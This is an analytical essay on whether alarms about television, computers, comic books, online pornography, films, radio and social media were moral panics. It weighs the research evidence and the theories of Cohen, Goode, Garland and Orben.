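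The study had no control group. Every family got the Internet, so the researchers could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. People who were lonely at the start did not go on to use the Internet more, which makes it less likely that loneliness caused the use. But someone who changed schools or lost a job halfway through might have become lonelier and spent more time online. A second set of families without the Internet would have shown how much people's social lives changed anyway over those years.

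### Why the harm faded

In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2002), the same team followed up 208 people from the project, including some whom the first analysis had left out. After three years, the negative effects had dissipated. The team also surveyed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and followed them through 1998 and 1999. In that group, heavier Internet users generally became more socially involved and felt better.

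One likely reason is that more of their friends had gone online. Someone who joined in 1995 could email few people they already knew, so they often spent an hour online with strangers or alone. Over the next few years, home computers spread quickly and many of the new owners connected to the Internet. By 1998 the same person could spend that hour emailing a sister in another city. This explanation still relies on displacement, but the time spent online had become more sociable.

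The novelty may also have worn off. New users spend hours learning and exploring, and may neglect their families until the excitement passes. But the 1998–99 survey included many beginners, who generally did well from the start. That favours the explanation that the Internet had changed, although people who buy their own computer may differ from families who accept a free one.

Chance is a third possibility. The original effects and sample were both small, and a second study of the same size might have found nothing. Researchers also recruited the original families largely through schools and community organisations, so many of them had busy social lives that were likely to become a little quieter. That could explain an average decline, but not why heavier users declined more. Nobody has separated these explanations, because researchers would have had to give some families the Internet in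 1995 and withhold it from similar ones.

In the later survey, outgoing people and those with plenty of support from friends and family did better the more they used the Internet, while introverts and people with little support did worse. Kraut and colleagues called this a "rich get richer" pattern. An average benefit could therefore hide worse outcomes for the people critics worried about most. But this survey also compared people who chose how much to use the Internet, so their Internet use may not have caused the differences.

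The claim that the Internet makes people lonely was false as a general statement, and the evidence in 1998 supported only a tentative warning about new users. The researchers' own claim was fairer than the headline. They reported that the effects were small, acknowledged the value of online communication and later published results that contradicted their best-known finding. A narrower claim, that heavy use can leave already isolated people worse off, is still plausible. These surveys ended before social media, so they cannot show whether that claim is true of the services people use now.

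## What a moral panic is, and whether these critiques were one

A moral panic happens to a society, so one author's exaggeration does not amount to one. Two similar alarms, over comic books in 1954 and online pornography in 1995, are useful comparisons for deciding whether the alarm over television and computers was a moral panic.

### Cohen's account

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term well known. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the reaction to the Mods and the Rockers, two groups of young people who clashed at British seaside resorts in the 1960s. One newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history". From this case Cohen drew a typical sequence:

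1. A person, group or event comes to look like a threat to society's values.
2. The mass media present it in a simplified and stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it.
4. Experts offer their diagnoses and remedies.
5. The authorities find ways of coping, or fall back on old ones.
6. The threat disappears or fades, or else gets worse and becomes more visible.

Cohen called the people who get the blame "folk devils". In the introduction to the 2002 edition, he explained that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated the problem itself or its importance next to more serious ones, not that the problem is imaginary.

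One of his later examples concerns the media. In February 1993, two ten-year-old boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool. The trial judge suspected that violent videos might be part of the explanation, newspapers linked the murder to the horror film *Child's Play 3*, and *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos. Four months later, a senior police officer revealed that checks on the families' homes and rental records showed that the boys had watched neither that film nor anything like it, which left no evidence that such videos had led to the murder.

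### The five criteria

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out:

- Concern: people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group, as polls, press coverage or lobbying would show.
- Hostility: they treat that group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
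- Disproportion: the concern is greater than the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought the concept rested on disproportion. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks their list leaves out two things that mattered to Cohen. One is the moral soul-searching that a panic involves. The other is that people treat the offending behaviour as a symptom of something larger, such as the decline of the family or of authority.

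### Justified alarm, cultural criticism and media panic

Justified alarm can have every feature on the list except disproportion. In the 1980s and early 1990s, stories spread in America and Britain of secret cults that abused and sacrificed children. Garland regards those stories as fantasy, but points out that ordinary neglect and sexual abuse were real and would have led to new controls even without hysterical reporting. He also notes that sociologists have terms for overreaction and denial but none for a reaction that is about right.

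Cultural criticism judges a way of life and need not single out anyone as an enemy. A critic who says that Americans have become frivolous is criticising ordinary people, probably including the reader.

There are also narrower terms for alarms about media. The Danish scholar Kirsten Drotner coined "media panic" for emotional debates that divide people into those for and against a new medium. According to the encyclopedia article *Media panic*, Drotner observed that the media both start and spread these debates, which mostly concern children. Alice Marwick, who studied the American alarm over the social network MySpace, used "technopanic" for alarms that treat young people's use of new media as a sickness and lead to attempts to control it. The policy blog Technology Liberation Front's *Ongoing Series* uses the word for fear of a technology itself, not merely of what it carries, and adds that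 such fears do not always concern children. A technopanic in the blog's sense rests on a medium claim, while one in Marwick's sense could equally rest on a content claim.

Orben's "technology panic" is a broader concept still, because it requires neither a folk devil nor a sudden rise and fall in concern. Television clearly caused a technology panic, but it is harder to say whether it also caused a moral panic.

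### Comic books in 1954

The American campaign against comic books fits Cohen's sequence well. In 1940 the literary editor Sterling North attacked comics in the *Chicago Daily News* as a national disgrace, and in 1948 children in several towns burned piles of them in public. The best-known opponent was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children at a clinic in Harlem. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), Wertham argued that crime comics, a term he stretched to cover Superman and Batman, taught children how to commit crimes and hardened them to cruelty. He also thought the Batman stories encouraged homosexual fantasies.

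A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on comics in New York that April and June. Wertham told the senators that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". William Gaines, who published horror comics, said that a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste for a comic of that kind. Gaines had already given up his horror titles when the publishers adopted a code in October. The code banned vampires and werewolves, kept the words "horror" and "terror" out of titles, and required good to triumph over evil. Many distributors refused comics without its seal.

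Wertham did not compare delinquents with similar children who stayed out of trouble, a flaw that readers could have spotted in 1954. Nearly all American children read comics, so it proved nothing that delinquents read them too.

Other faults became known only after the Library of Congress opened Wertham's files to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared the files with his book and reported in 2012 that he had altered, exaggerated and sometimes invented evidence. For example, he blamed comics for a 13-year-old girl's truancy without mentioning that she belonged to a gang and had run away from home. He also combined two young men's statements about Batman into one, and left out that they found Tarzan and the Sub-Mariner more appealing. Wertham's case that comics were harmful depended on these stories, so Tilley's findings leave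 little support for it, though they do not prove that comics were harmless.

### Online pornography in 1995

In June 1995 the *Georgetown Law Journal* published a study of pornography on computer networks by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. *Time* made it a cover story. The study's most quoted finding was that 83.5% of the pictures in certain groups on Usenet, a system of public discussion boards, were pornographic. Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that the figure applied to all photographs on the Internet.

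The *Time* article itself contained figures that should have prevented this mistake. Pornographic picture files made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet accounted for 11.5% of Internet traffic:

share of Internet traffic = 0.03 × 0.115 = 0.0035, or about a third of one per cent

This calculation is rough because it mixes a count of messages with a volume of traffic, and a picture takes up far more space than a typed message, but the true share was far below 83.5%. Much of Rimm's other material came from private bulletin boards that charged adults for access and were not part of the Internet. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who taught marketing at Vanderbilt University, soon published a detailed criticism online, and *Time* acknowledged the objections before the end of July.

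The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to display indecent material online where minors could see it. The Senate approved the Act by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June, before the magazine appeared, although people often blame Rimm's study for the law. The Act's supporters could then quote a number from the study. President Clinton signed the Act in February 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down its ban on indecency in June 1997 because the ban restricted lawful speech between adults.

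Researchers disagree about whether this was a moral panic. Critcher lists Internet pornography among cases that seemed to have the necessary elements but did not become panics. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) includes it among media technologies that other researchers have described as objects of moral panics. That study tested the idea on Dutch reactions to ChatGPT. The main doubt is whether there was a consensus. House Speaker Newt Gingrich, civil liberties groups and a great many Internet users opposed the Act as a violation of free speech.

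### The criteria applied

| | Comic books, 1954 | Television criticism, 1980s | Online pornography, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | High, with Senate hearings | Widespread, but decades old | High and rising fast |
| Hostility | Strong, towards publishers of crime and horror comics | Weak, and mostly towards the networks | Strong, towards pornographers and child molesters |
| Consensus | Broad, though publishers and some experts objected | Fairly broad among doctors on violence, little on anything else | Broad in the Senate, but with organised opposition outside it |
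| Disproportion | Yes, judged by the evidence offered | Large for some claims, small or absent for others | Yes about the amount, unclear about the harm |
| Volatility | Peaks in 1948 and 1954, then a decline after the code | No | Yes, with a peak of a few months |
| Overall fit | Close | Poor | Partial |

Television criticism most clearly fails the test of volatility, because a concern that lasted at least 44 years is hard to call a sudden eruption. Congress first held hearings on television violence in 1952, and a government task force later called such violence "one major contributory factor" in American violence, as Orben notes. The complaint was still current in 1996, when the law that contained the Decency Act also required new sets to have a V-chip, a device that lets parents block programmes.

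The television column also combines two campaigns. Doctors and officials warned about violent programmes, and their campaign had some features of a panic, including public hearings and expert agreement. Their more modest claims were reasonable, but Centerwall's estimate of the murders television caused was not. Postman and Mander made different complaints, which few officials took up.

### The missing enemy in Postman and Roszak

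Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* does not have one. He made fun of newsreaders and television preachers, but he blamed a taste for amusement that nearly everyone shared rather than a particular group.

Cohen adds that a successful panic needs a "soft target", someone with little power and preferably no way to answer in public. Gaines, whose company was small and whose testimony went badly, nearly fit that description. But the television networks were rich, politically influential and easily able to reply to their critics.

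The critiques also lacked broad public consensus. Up to Postman's death in 2003, his book sold an average of about 11,000 copies a year, in a country where nearly every home had a television. Readers who agreed with him mostly kept watching. The critique also didn't rise and fall suddenly, since professors were still assigning the book twenty years after it was published.

Roszak fits even less well, because in 1986 most public excitement about computers was favourable. He was arguing against a consensus, and schools kept buying computers. The companies and enthusiasts he blamed for overselling them were not outcasts.

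These two authors' work does have the features that Garland adds to the list. Postman's tone is moral throughout, and he treated a cheerful newsreader as a symptom of a culture in decline. That may be why readers who dislike the book see it as a panic. But if these features were enough, most sermons and a good deal of social criticism would also count as moral panics, so the other five are needed too.

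A book can help start a panic, as Wertham's did, because senators and publishers acted on the kind of alarm he raised. Mander's might have done the same if politicians had taken up his demand to abolish television, but they ignored it. Winn and Healy fit Drotner's idea of a media panic better than Postman does, since they wrote mainly about children. But Winn claimed that television is addictive for only some children, which is milder than the usual talk of a lost generation.

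### Whether anyone can measure disproportion

The most serious objection to the concept of a moral panic is that nobody can judge whether an alarm is disproportionate without knowing how much harm there is, and people usually raise alarms before anyone knows. The best American study of television and test scores appeared about thirty years after Winn published *The Plug-In Drug* in 1977, so a sociologist who dismissed the book as a panic at the time would have been guessing at least as much as she was.

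Garland describes how the researcher Philip Jenkins came close to making this mistake. Jenkins had written several books about exaggerated social menaces, and he set out to show that child pornography on the Internet was another. He found a large amount of it, much of it worse than he had imagined. "I was wrong," he wrote in 2001, and he ended up trying to raise public concern. His finding does not support Rimm's figures, which were about pornography in general, but it shows that an alarm based on bad statistics can still include a serious problem.

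Goode, the concept's main defender on this point, replies that disproportion has recognizable signs. In a panic, people repeat horror stories that turn out to be false, treat the rarest outcomes as typical, and use words such as "epidemic" and "plague". Politicians propose laws that set aside constitutional rights. His example is the American alarm over the drug LSD. In 1966 the chairman of a New Jersey drug commission called it a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam War. A study published in *Science* in 1967 reported that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 got much less attention.

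Goode also suggests comparing the reactions to different harms. Drinking during pregnancy causes lasting damage to children, but in the 1960s it provoked far less outrage than LSD did. This comparison requires only confidence that the neglected harm is at least as bad, not an exact measure of either. Goode argues that some critics of the concept contradict themselves by saying that nobody can compare a threat with the reaction to it, and then saying that the reaction to LSD was a rational response to the threat.

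Goode is right about the contradiction, but his clues show something slightly different from disproportion. They show that people are arguing badly, and people can argue badly about a real danger. It is better to separate two comparisons:

- alarm compared with the evidence available at the time, which anyone can make straight away
- alarm compared with the harm that later research finds, which may take decades

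Wertham's claims fail the first comparison, as do those of Rimm's more excited readers, and a sceptic could have said so in 1954 or 1995. Mander's claims about hypnosis fail it too. Only the second comparison can establish disproportion in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense, and its result varies by claim. People were too alarmed about television's effect on young American children's average test scores, but most were not alarmed enough about its effect on turnout in midterm elections.

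Some disagreements would remain even if researchers had measured everything. Cohen defends the idea of proportion by pointing out that a newspaper is exaggerating if it describes a country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers when the country receives about 200 false claims a year. But he admits that statistics cannot capture what a problem means to people, and that his critics are right to see a tension in claiming a universal standard while conceding that people construct it. Garland sensibly argues that researchers can be objective about rates, damage and risks, but will go on disagreeing about how much a moral loss matters. Measuring the decline of print, for example, would not settle how upset people ought to be about it.

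### A label in place of an answer

Garland points out that the term "moral panic" is almost always used by outsiders, hardly ever by the people caught up in one, and describes it as "the analyst's revenge" on people who label others. The young sociologists who developed the term in the 1960s often had more in common with drug users and rebels than with the police, and Garland sums up their message to respectable society as "Relax, don't panic". That message can be correct, but a worried parent still needs to know whether a particular programme is doing harm.

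Sociologists have also used the label selectively. Garland knows of very few who have applied it to a concern they share. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several leading experts on moral panics declined to use the term for the American reaction, although they recognised that the reaction fitted the model in most respects. Cohen concedes that left-leaning liberals have mostly used the term against conservative causes. He says he would like to encourage "something like moral panics" about massacres and torture, which people too easily ignore.

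He has also had doubts about the word "panic". He calls it unfortunate because it suggests a mob out of control, though he still thinks it works as an extended metaphor. Some later writers take the irrationality literally. Greco and Brown, in *The Last Moral Panic*, define a moral panic as collective behaviour that is meant to correct a problem but rests on an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat. This definition makes the charge much harder to prove, because a mother in 1954 who took away her son's comics on the advice of a psychiatrist with years of clinical experience may have been mistaken without being irrational.

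Critcher defends the model as only an ideal type, a simplified pattern that helps a researcher begin an analysis. He thinks many objections are complaints about careless use. This is a fair defence of scholars who go on to check the claims, but a weaker one of a columnist who writes "moral panic" without checking them. Wertham's claims about comics were refuted by his lack of a comparison group and by Tilley's archival work, not by the label. A reader who had only the label could not distinguish Wertham from Jenkins.

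Critcher and Garland both discuss a further complaint that the model belongs to a time when a few newspapers could speak for everyone. Today the supposed folk devils have their own outlets and allies, so what starts as a panic may become an open fight. The events of 1995 support this, because Internet users were among the people the alarm threatened, and they publicly exposed the flaws in Rimm's study within weeks.

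### Debates about children and media

Buckingham and Jensen (2012), in *Beyond 'Media Panics'*, combine several of these objections and apply them to arguments about children. They doubt that scholars who use the theory can justify their claims to know the facts, to identify people's motives and to be the rational party. They also criticize the theory for a "presentist" view of history, which judges people in the past by what seems obvious now. Some comics on sale in 1954 showed dismemberment and torture, and a parent did not need to be a reactionary to dislike them, even if comics look innocent to adults who grew up with superhero films.

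They suggest two other approaches: social constructionism, which studies how particular groups persuade the public that something is a problem, and new cultural history, which examines why an argument made sense to the people who made it. Jensen (2012), in *Nobody Panicked! The 1950s' Debate on Children's Comics Consumption*, rejects the word "panic" for the comics debate of the 1950s. But her research is on Scandinavia, and a calm debate there would not show that Americans were calm.

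Defenders answer that they can study both how people define a problem and the actual conditions. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* argues for this approach so that researchers can still test for exaggeration. This seems right for comics, since a historian can explain sympathetically why parents believed Wertham and still report that he changed his evidence.

Buckingham and Jensen also argue that the theory of media panics neglects the hopeful claims people make about media alongside the fearful ones, a criticism especially relevant to computers. President Clinton's plans for classroom computers had little evidence behind them, and Oppenheimer and Cuban were the ones asking for proof. Concern about schools without computers was probably further out of proportion to the evidence than concern about schools with them, but none of the five criteria would have drawn attention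 to it, because it rested on a hope and had no folk devil.

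## Why similar alarms follow each new medium

Hopes and fears about a new medium tend to arrive together. Early promoters of film called it "a means for education", and admirers of television thought it was the biggest classroom the world had ever seen. Wartella and Jennings (2000), in *Children and Computers*, describe how opponents blamed films, radio and television in turn for juvenile crime. These media may share some harmful feature, adults may react to any new medium in much the same way whatever it does to children, or both may be true.

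### Children at the cinema

By 1931 about forty national religious and educational groups wanted the American government to regulate films. The Payne Fund, a foundation, had already begun to pay university psychologists and sociologists to study how films affected children. In 1933 Charters wrote in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* that adults did not understand films because they were new, and that nobody yet knew their general effect on children.

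Kellogg presented the results to magazine readers in *Minds Made by the Movies* in May 1933. The researchers had counted 449 crimes or attempted crimes in 115 films. They had also attached a device to children's bedsprings to record every movement. After an evening at the cinema, boys were 26% more restless than usual and girls 14%. Of 110 young men in prison, 49% said films had first made them want to carry a gun. A neurologist compared the effect of very frightening scenes to shell shock.

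Some of this research was good. Peterson and Thurstone, in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, measured what 133 pupils in a small Illinois town thought of Germans before and after they saw *Four Sons*, a film sympathetic to Germans. The film made the pupils like Germans more, and they still did five months later. In another town, *The Birth of a Nation* made children more prejudiced against Black people, and 62% of the increase remained after five months. The prisoners' statements are much weaker evidence. Children who never went to prison also saw about one film programme a week, so the researchers needed to ask them the same questions. Wertham's later case against comic books had the same flaw.

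Two of the Payne Fund researchers, Shuttleworth and Mark May, did make a careful comparison. Shuttleworth's *Measuring the Influence of Motion-Picture Attendance on Conduct and Attitudes* describes how they picked 516 frequent and 543 infrequent filmgoers from nearly 6,000 children, so that the two groups were alike in age, sex, school grade, intelligence and home background. The frequent filmgoers behaved worse and had less desirable attitudes. Shuttleworth grouped the differences into 37 patterns and could trace only four directly to films. He thought 24 arose at least partly because children who disliked school and struggled to keep busy were more likely to go to the cinema. He concluded that nobody could tell whether films or this selection mattered more.

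Kellogg did not mention this study. He told his readers that the evidence of films' effect on juvenile behaviour was clear.

### Radio "addiction"

Americans owned 17 million radios in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. In *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime* (1941), the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on several hundred children aged 6 to 16. According to Orben, Preston judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The children who consumed the most were more nervous, and they ate and slept worse.

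Nervous children may have been more drawn to crime dramas, so Preston's finding has the weakness that Shuttleworth had identified eight years earlier. A definition of severe addiction that covers more than half of all children is also probably too broad to be useful.

Many experts disagreed with Preston. *Chills and thrills* (Dennis, 1998) reviewed the press of the 1930s and 1940s and found that most of the experts who commented thought radio thrillers were harmless for most listeners, and perhaps even good for them. But *Time* reported a speech by Wayne Coy, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, citing a poll in which 90% of more than 300 paediatricians, psychologists and other specialists said crime programmes had a bad psychological effect on children. Neither group had much evidence, because psychologists did little research on the question until television arrived, and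 people stopped worrying about radio drama without anyone having shown that it was safe.

### The same stages of research

Wartella and Reeves (1985), in *Historical Trends in Research on Children and the Media*, examined American research from 1900 to 1960 and found similar stages for each medium. Researchers first asked which children used the medium and for how long. They then looked for physical and emotional harm, and later for changes in what children knew, believed and did. When a new medium became popular, most of the research moved to it.

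The conclusions were similar too. The Payne Fund researchers mostly concluded that a film's effect depended on the child's age, sex, character, parents and surroundings. About thirty years later, a well-known study of television found that its effects depended on the kind of programme, child and situation. The Surgeon General's committee reached much the same conclusion about violent programmes in 1972. Wartella (2018), in *A Brief History of Children and Media Research*, still advised researchers to attend to "child, content, context".

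This repetition has some value, even though it looks wasteful. Several groups of researchers have reached the same answer about different media, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that a medium affects all children alike. Their agreement is less useful to a parent or a legislator, who needs to know which children are at risk and how much use is too much.

### Orben's cycle

Orben explains the repetition as a four-stage cycle. She named it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever.

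The cycle begins with a panic. A new technology takes up more and more of children's free time, and adults connect it with a trend that already worries them, such as juvenile crime in the 1950s or teenage depression in the 2010s. Technological determinism adds to the alarm. In one survey that Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is a force nobody can stop.

Politicians then take up the cause and hand the problem to scientists. A politician who stands up to a technology company appears to be defending children, and may avoid harder subjects such as poverty or racial injustice. Orben gives the example of Matt Hancock, who promoted limits on teenagers' screen time when he was Britain's health secretary, and won good press but achieved relatively little. Psychologists also benefit, because research on an alarming technology brings them money and attention.

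In the third stage, scientists repeat work already done on earlier media. They have no general theory of how media affect people, so they first treat the new technology as one thing and its users as one group. They only later distinguish between kinds of content and kinds of children, or ask whether troubled children seek out the medium. May Seagoe, who studied children and television, complained as early as 1951 that researchers seemed to go through the same stages with each new medium.

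Finally, a new panic begins before researchers have answered the questions raised by the last one. By the time they understand a technology's effects, so many people and businesses depend on it that governments can change it only slowly and at great expense. Public attention and research money then move to the next technology.

Television fits the third stage well. A 1980 review of nearly 3,000 studies, which Wartella and Jennings describe, linked the mere availability of television to slower verbal development. Gentzkow and Shapiro later used the freeze on television licences as a natural experiment and found no such average loss among American children who had television before they started school. If researchers had used the freeze earlier, most of those 3,000 studies could have been unnecessary.

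The last stage fits less well, because Congress was still acting on television violence in 1996, when politicians also had video games and the Internet to worry about. Orben acknowledges that researchers disagree about how quickly interest in an old medium fades. Her cycle explains why research comes too late to settle an alarm, but it doesn't show whether the alarm is justified, since a harmful technology could go through the same four stages.

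### Why adults think the young are getting worse

Complaints about the young are much older than electronic media. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) looked for a psychological cause of these complaints in five studies of American adults, with 3,458 people in the first three. On average, the adults thought children respected their elders less and enjoyed reading less than children used to, but they did not think children had become less intelligent.

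Adults were more likely to see a decline in the traits they were strong in themselves. Those with more respect for authority saw a greater loss of respect for elders, those who recognised more authors' names saw a greater loss of interest in reading, and those with larger vocabularies were more likely to think that children had become less intelligent. These links were modest, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.27, 0.23 and 0.17 respectively.

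Protzko and Schooler think memory is partly responsible. Adults who now enjoy reading remember that they and their childhood friends enjoyed it too, so today's children seem worse by comparison. To test this, the researchers gave 1,500 people a reading test and told each of them, at random, that they had scored in either the top or the bottom 15% of the population. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this reduced their belief that children had changed. The effect was tiny, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 25.

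Protzko and Schooler's decision to ask about reading also causes a problem, because far fewer American teenagers read for fun almost every day than in 1984. Adults who told them that children enjoyed reading less were probably right, and well-read people may have noticed a real decline sooner than others. Protzko and Schooler admit that they cannot rule out real declines, but argue that children can hardly have been getting steadily worse for 2,500 years. That is a good argument against a continuous decline since ancient Greece, but it doesn't rule out a decline since 1984.

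In a later study, *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) asked 1,500 Americans which technologies and social changes were contributing to a decline in young people. Social media ranked first.

| Technology | Adults who blamed it |
|---|---|
| Social media | 72.9% |
| The Internet | 58.8% |
| Smartphones | 53.9% |
| Television | 31.0% |
| Radio | 5.3% |
| Novels | 2.1% |

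In Protzko and Schooler's survey, people were 56% more likely to blame an item on a list of possible causes for children's apparent decline if they had not grown up with it. The gap was about nine percentage points, and it fell to four when the researchers allowed for people distrusting some items more than others. Unfamiliarity seems to matter, but it accounts for only a little of the difference in how often people blamed social media and radio. The researchers also told people that children appeared to be in decline before asking for the causes, so the survey cannot show how many would have thought so unprompted. Protzko and Schooler make no claim about whether any of these technologies is harmful.

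### The belief in moral decline

The belief in decline extends to adults. Mastroianni and Gilbert's *The illusion of moral decline* (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming less honest, kind or moral. On 84% of the questions, most people said that morality had declined, and they were as likely to say so in the early surveys as in the late ones.

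Mastroianni and Gilbert then tested whether the decline had happened. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, such as whether the respondent had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue. About 4.5 million people had answered them between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers, which Mastroianni and Gilbert considered negligible.

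This result leaves more room for change than it seems to. Suppose that the share of people who answer yes to a question falls steadily from 50% to 41% over the years of a survey:

variance explained by the year = 0.09² ÷ 12 = 0.0007

share of all variance in the answers = 0.0007 ÷ 0.25 = 0.3%

A fall of nine percentage points would be much smaller than the collapse people describe, though many would still call it a real change. Other evidence points the opposite way. Americans cooperated more in 2017 than in 1956 in laboratory games that test whether strangers will cooperate.

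Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the present looks worse than the past because people hear mostly bad things about strangers, while their bad memories fade faster than their good ones. If this is right, people should see less moral decline among those they know well and none before their own birth. Two further studies supported both predictions. In one, 387 Americans rated people's morality on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was 5.14 for the year twenty years before their birth, 5.13 for the year they were born and 4.27 for 2021. Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that other explanations could produce the same results.

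These studies concern kindness and honesty, so they help little in judging claims about voter turnout or test scores. They are more relevant to Postman, who contrasted a serious age of print with a trivial present. But he placed the best years of public discussion long before his birth in 1931, and Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation does not predict a rosy view of the time before a person was born. He knew that age from books and speeches that people had thought worth keeping, and that selection is a different source of bias.

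### Chosen examples and recurring costs

Writers who describe the history of media panics usually choose alarms that now seem silly, such as fears of novels and radio serials, because they are entertaining to read about. They leave out alarms that proved correct, because those soon look like common sense. A long list of past alarms is therefore poor evidence of how often people have been wrong.

Worries can also recur because every medium takes time from something else, and the amount of time has grown. Wartella puts media use at 10 hours a week for teenagers in the 1930s and 9 hours a day for Americans aged 8 to 18 in 2015, which would be about six times as much. The surveys did not measure the same things, and a child who listens to music while scrolling through a phone may count the same hour twice. Even so, parents in 2015 had more reason to complain about lost time than parents in 1935.

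A complaint about access can also be wrong about one technology but right about a later one. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, warned that no lock could keep radio out of the home. She exaggerated, since a parent could switch off the family set, but her warning is closer to the truth about a phone that a child takes to bed.

### When science is too slow

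A harm may exist even if nobody has proved it. Orben herself made this argument with J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University in a 2025 paper in *Science*, which the University of Cambridge summarised. They describe a "failing cycle" in which technology companies leave safety research to outside scientists but deny them the money and data to do it well. Good evidence then arrives late or never, governments hesitate to regulate, and the companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias compares this with how oil and chemical companies used the slow pace of science to avoid responsibility.

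Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for beginning to test remedies. Members of the public or a panel of experts would set the standard for each case, and it would fall further if a company obstructed research. Scientists could then test a safer design while still investigating the harm. Orben and Matias also want public registers where people can report harm from technology, much as they report polluted rivers.

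A register of reported harms would help researchers decide what to study, but it could not show what caused the harm. Prisoners made the same kind of report when they told the Payne Fund researchers that films had taught them burglary. A lower standard of proof is easier to defend if the remedy is easy to apply and reverse. If a platform turns off night-time notifications for some teenagers and their sleep doesn't improve, it can turn them on again. A permanent ban affects far more people and needs better evidence.

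### Social media

The American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He and his research partner Zach Rausch have argued that this alarm differs from earlier ones. Depression and anxiety rose sharply among teenagers, especially girls, in several countries in the early 2010s, just as smartphones and social media became part of their daily lives. Many young people share the worry. In a 2024 Harris Poll survey that Haidt helped to publicise, nearly half of American adults aged 18 to 27 wished that nobody had invented TikTok. A teenager who gives up the platforms alone may also become isolated, because friends use them together.

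Young adults' complaints about social media are the best evidence that unfamiliarity does not explain all of the alarm, since they grew up with it. But they may partly be repeating what they have heard from their elders. A rise in harm after social media spread is weaker evidence. Centerwall also argued from timing, because homicide rose after television spread, but the American homicide rate later fell by nearly half while people went on watching television.

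Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in her 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had found either no effects or small, mixed ones. She also pointed out that teenagers who already have mental health problems may use social media more, the same point Shuttleworth made about filmgoers. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist, and Orben had found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in teenagers' well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. In a study of 72 countries, Przybylski and Matti Vuorre found no sign that the spread of Facebook had caused widespread psychological harm.

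Haidt and Rausch object that such averages combine boys with girls, and social media with television and homework on a computer. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation nearer 0.2. That would still account for only about 4% of the variation in girls' well-being, and part of the correlation may arise because unhappy girls go online more.

### What trials can miss

Random assignment would normally separate these explanations, but Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that trials of individual users can miss effects on whole groups. Their clearest example is an experiment in which Facebook users could tell their friends that they had voted. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends, so a study of the first group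 alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

Many trials ask people to give up social media for a few days or weeks, which raises two further problems. First, the effects of using it may outlast a short break. A habit or an illness that took years to develop may not disappear in a month, just as someone who stopped using a language app for a week would still remember nearly all they had learned. Second, stopping can be unpleasant at first. In a two-week trial of giving up cigarettes, smokers would become irritable and gain weight, which could make smoking look beneficial.

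These are good reasons not to treat a trial that finds no harm as proof of safety, but they are not evidence of harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues generally expect trials to underestimate effects, but they also say that group behaviour can weaken or even reverse an effect on individuals. Someone who accepts every trial that finds harm and rejects every trial that finds none is no longer testing whether the medium is harmful.

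A natural experiment avoids some of these problems. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so a whole campus of friends gained access together. Economists who compared campuses found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. This is among the better evidence that a social network can do harm. But the students were adults using an early version of Facebook on computers, and the result may not apply to a thirteen-year-old using TikTok on a phone.

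In March 2026, Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "social media" and found more than 1.5 million publications since 2020. In the same version of their paper, they described research on social media's causal effects as still inconclusive. Orben's cycle would predict this combination of enormous effort and slow progress.

A better test may come from Australia, which since December 2025 has required the main platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Unlike a trial of individuals, the rule applies to whole groups of friends, and researchers can compare children just below the age limit with those just above it. If fifteen-year-olds who lose their accounts feel no better, the accounts may have done lasting harm or none at all. Results for children who were ten when the law took effect will be more informative, because many of them have never had an account.

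## What past false alarms prove about a new one

People often answer a worry about a new technology by listing old worries that now look silly. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, for example, answers warnings about generative AI by recalling that Socrates had complained about writing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People raised alarms about earlier media.
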